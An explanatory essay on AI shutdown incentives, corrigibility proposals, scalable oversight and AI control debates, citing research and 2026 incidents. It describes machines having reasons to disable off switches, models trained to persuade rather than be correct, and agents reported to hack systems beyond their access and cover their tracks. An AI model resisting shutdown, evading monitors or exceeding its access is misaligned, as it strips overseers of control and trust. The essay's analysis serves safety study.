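A machine can't finish its work if someone switches it off, so almost any goal gives it a reason to avoid that. Designers might try to solve this by rewarding it for shutting down. Suppose the machine gets 10 points for finishing a job. If it gets fewer than 10 for shutting down, it still has a reason to disable the switch. If it gets more, it has a reason to get people to press the switch. If it gets exactly 10, it has no reason to do either, but it also has no reason to keep the switch working or to put one in any new system it builds. Nate Soares and colleagues described this problem in 2015.

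Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed another approach, which is to make the machine unsure what people want. Suppose a robot thinks there is a 60% chance that its plan is worth 10 to its owner and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth an average of

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.

The robot could instead let its owner decide whether to switch it off. If she always judges correctly, she allows the plan when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, more than the robot would get by deciding for itself.

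People make mistakes, though. If the owner judges correctly with probability *p*, waiting is worth

0.6 × 10*p* − 0.4 × 10(1 − *p*) = 10*p* − 4,

which is better than acting at once only if *p* is above 0.6. If the robot were 95% sure that its plan was good, she would have to be right more than 95% of the time. In this example, the robot has a reason to defer only to someone whose judgment is more reliable than its own, so the safeguard gets weaker as the machine gets better. People may always know best what they want, but they may not know whether a complicated plan will give it to them.

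Microsoft has taken the more direct approach of requiring its models to accept shutdown. In September 2026, it published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for the models it develops itself. Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026) reports that these models must respect any attempt to interrupt them, correct them or shut them down. They must not pursue goals of their own, give themselves more access or keep working after their authorization expires. The companies and people who use the models can't override these rules.

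The draft also tries to remove a model's motive for breaking the rules. A model should count any violation as a failure, according to Business Standard's *Microsoft drafts AI code to keep all future systems under human control* (2026). If it can't complete a task without breaking a rule, it should fail the task, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else*. Such a model would gain nothing by disabling its off switch to get a job done. Microsoft combines this with capability control by limiting models to the access that a task requires, and it accepts that its systems will be narrower as a result.

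The code describes how models should behave, but Microsoft still has to find out whether training can make them behave that way. It had not trained any models on the draft before publishing it, and it expects to use a revised version from 2027. It also asked the public basic questions, including how to handle groups of AI systems and whether "human flourishing" is concrete enough to test for.

### How do you grade work that no human can match?

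A computer can check a proof in Lean without knowing anything about its author. Every step has to follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, which are the same whether a student or a superintelligence wrote the proof. That is why the Lean community could certify Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis the day after its release, despite its 17 million lines. A dishonest author would gain nothing unless it found a bug in the checker or got people to misunderstand the theorem's statement.

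Engineers can do something similar with software by specifying precisely what a program should do, then proving that the program meets the specification. Narayanan and Kapoor note that people already use this method, called formal verification, on code written by AI. But someone still has to write a specification that covers everything important. For example, a hospital could use a program proven to sort patients by urgency score and still treat them in the wrong order because the scores are wrong.

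Advice is much harder to check than a proof, which people can verify without trusting the machine that produced it. Suppose a superintelligence recommends that a government replace its pension system. Economists can check the arithmetic, but the recommendation also depends on how millions of people will behave over 40 years. If the economists disagree with the recommendation, they can't easily tell whether it is mistaken or accounts for something they missed. If the government follows the advice, it will never see what would have happened otherwise. Ministers would therefore have to decide whether to trust the machine.

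Training a system to give advice that people approve of can make its mistakes harder to catch. In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave people only a few minutes to check language models' answers to reading and programming questions. Training the models on human ratings made their answers more convincing but no more correct. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24% on the reading questions and 18% on the programming ones.

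People can also use AI to check AI, as METR's investigators did after the Hugging Face break-in. Reading the agents' records by hand would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part. Mother Jones reports that they didn't notice it lying but weren't confident they would have caught it. According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, called the AI's analysis "very credulous" because the agents' own reasoning often swayed it. A person could in principle have read the records of these present-day agents, but people might not be able to follow a superintelligence's records even with unlimited time.

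Making AI systems argue with each other may work better. In a 2024 experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues, two models defended opposing answers to a question about a story, and a human judge who hadn't read the story chose between them. Judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without any help. This is encouraging because the judges knew less than the debaters, as people would with a superintelligence. But each question had a correct answer in the text, and the judges could see which quotations were genuine, whereas a debate about pensions would give judges much less to check.

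### The case for ordinary engineering

Narayanan and Kapoor think the premise of this discussion is wrong. If AI won't be meaningfully more capable than people who use AI, nobody will have to outwit a vastly superior mind. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they argue that people can control AI without first giving it the right aims, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

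They don't want a person to approve every action. That would remove most of the benefit of automation, so the person would approve everything without looking, or the company would lose business to a less careful competitor. They prefer methods that engineers already use in other fields, which don't require anyone to know the AI's goals. For example, a company that lets an AI pay its bills could give it access to invoices but not to personnel files. It could stop all payments once the daily total reaches a limit, and hold each payment for a day so that staff can cancel it. A simpler and more reliable program could flag any payment to a new supplier. The company could also design the system so that no money leaves the account if it crashes.

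One objection is that a capable enough AI could get around such limits, perhaps by finding a flaw in the payment software or persuading an employee to raise the daily limit. AI is already good at both kinds of task. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that defenders can use AI too, and can look inside a system they control. The two also want several layers of defense, so that getting past one isn't enough.

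Some of these layers lie outside the AI. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the email will advertise shoes or steal passwords, so Narayanan and Kapoor would put more effort into email filters and safer browsers. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they suggest better screening of synthetic biology orders, which would help stop an attacker whether or not AI was involved. They call this approach resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. Kapoor and colleagues describe it as the most neglected defense against AI risks and say it should become the central one, with alignment (giving AI the right aims) as one part of a broader set.

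Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments have been slow to invest in resilience. Building resilience takes new laws, money and cooperation between many agencies, whereas a president can restrict a few AI companies by executive order. They think such restrictions would gain little time, because the models available to everyone are at most a few months behind the best ones.

Many of Narayanan and Kapoor's proposals would be useful even if Bostrom is right, including early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and a duty to report accidents. But they also support competition and openly available models, so that society doesn't depend on a handful of companies. They acknowledge that this could make a superintelligence harder to control, since more people could release one. Limiting powerful AI to a few companies makes it easier to monitor, but it concentrates power and leaves everyone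 exposed if one company's safeguards fail. Narayanan and Kapoor would promote open models cautiously and be ready to change course.

### What evidence would favor each side?

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI with the wrong aims does enormous harm, a "speculative" risk. They mean that the true risk might be zero and that research could help show whether it is. They compare it to the risk from the asteroid YR4. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question.

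The most useful measurements of AI would be those for which the two sides expect different results. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a badly designed system will fail in minor ways before anyone trusts it with important work. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it ignored traffic laws, its makers would redesign it long before it ran a factory. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, smaller failures should come before serious ones, companies should be able to fix the causes, and properly applied limits should keep working as AI improves. Bostrom's view would gain support if systems passed long and varied tests and then behaved differently once they had more access, or if they kept getting past limits that engineers had applied correctly.

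A long record of safe operation by systems no more capable than their operators would only slightly favor Narayanan and Kapoor's view over Bostrom's, because Bostrom also expects ordinary safeguards to work on such systems. A better test would use skills at which AI already beats people. For example, if the best AI hackers repeatedly failed to break out of well-built test environments, that would be real evidence that people can contain a system more skilled than they are.

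The incidents of 2026 are evidence against the claim that control isn't particularly hard. OpenAI has plenty of money and expertise, yet its agents hacked through several systems over two months before anyone realized what they were doing, as The Indian Express reports. In May, METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from leading companies deliberately acted against their users' intentions, and in some of these the agents tried to cover their tracks, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. But people did eventually discover the Hugging Face break-in, and OpenAI responded by strengthening its security and slowing some of its research. Narayanan and Kapoor's approach relies on learning in this way from failures that society can survive.

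Which controls would help depends on why the safeguards failed. METR wants independent experts to investigate the worst incidents, with permission to run the models and examine their training data. If they mostly find missing access controls and careless monitoring, ordinary engineering could prevent most repeats. If they find that training taught the models to pursue high scores regardless of the rules, and that the models got past controls that engineers had set up properly, then tighter permissions would only postpone the problem, as Bostrom expects.
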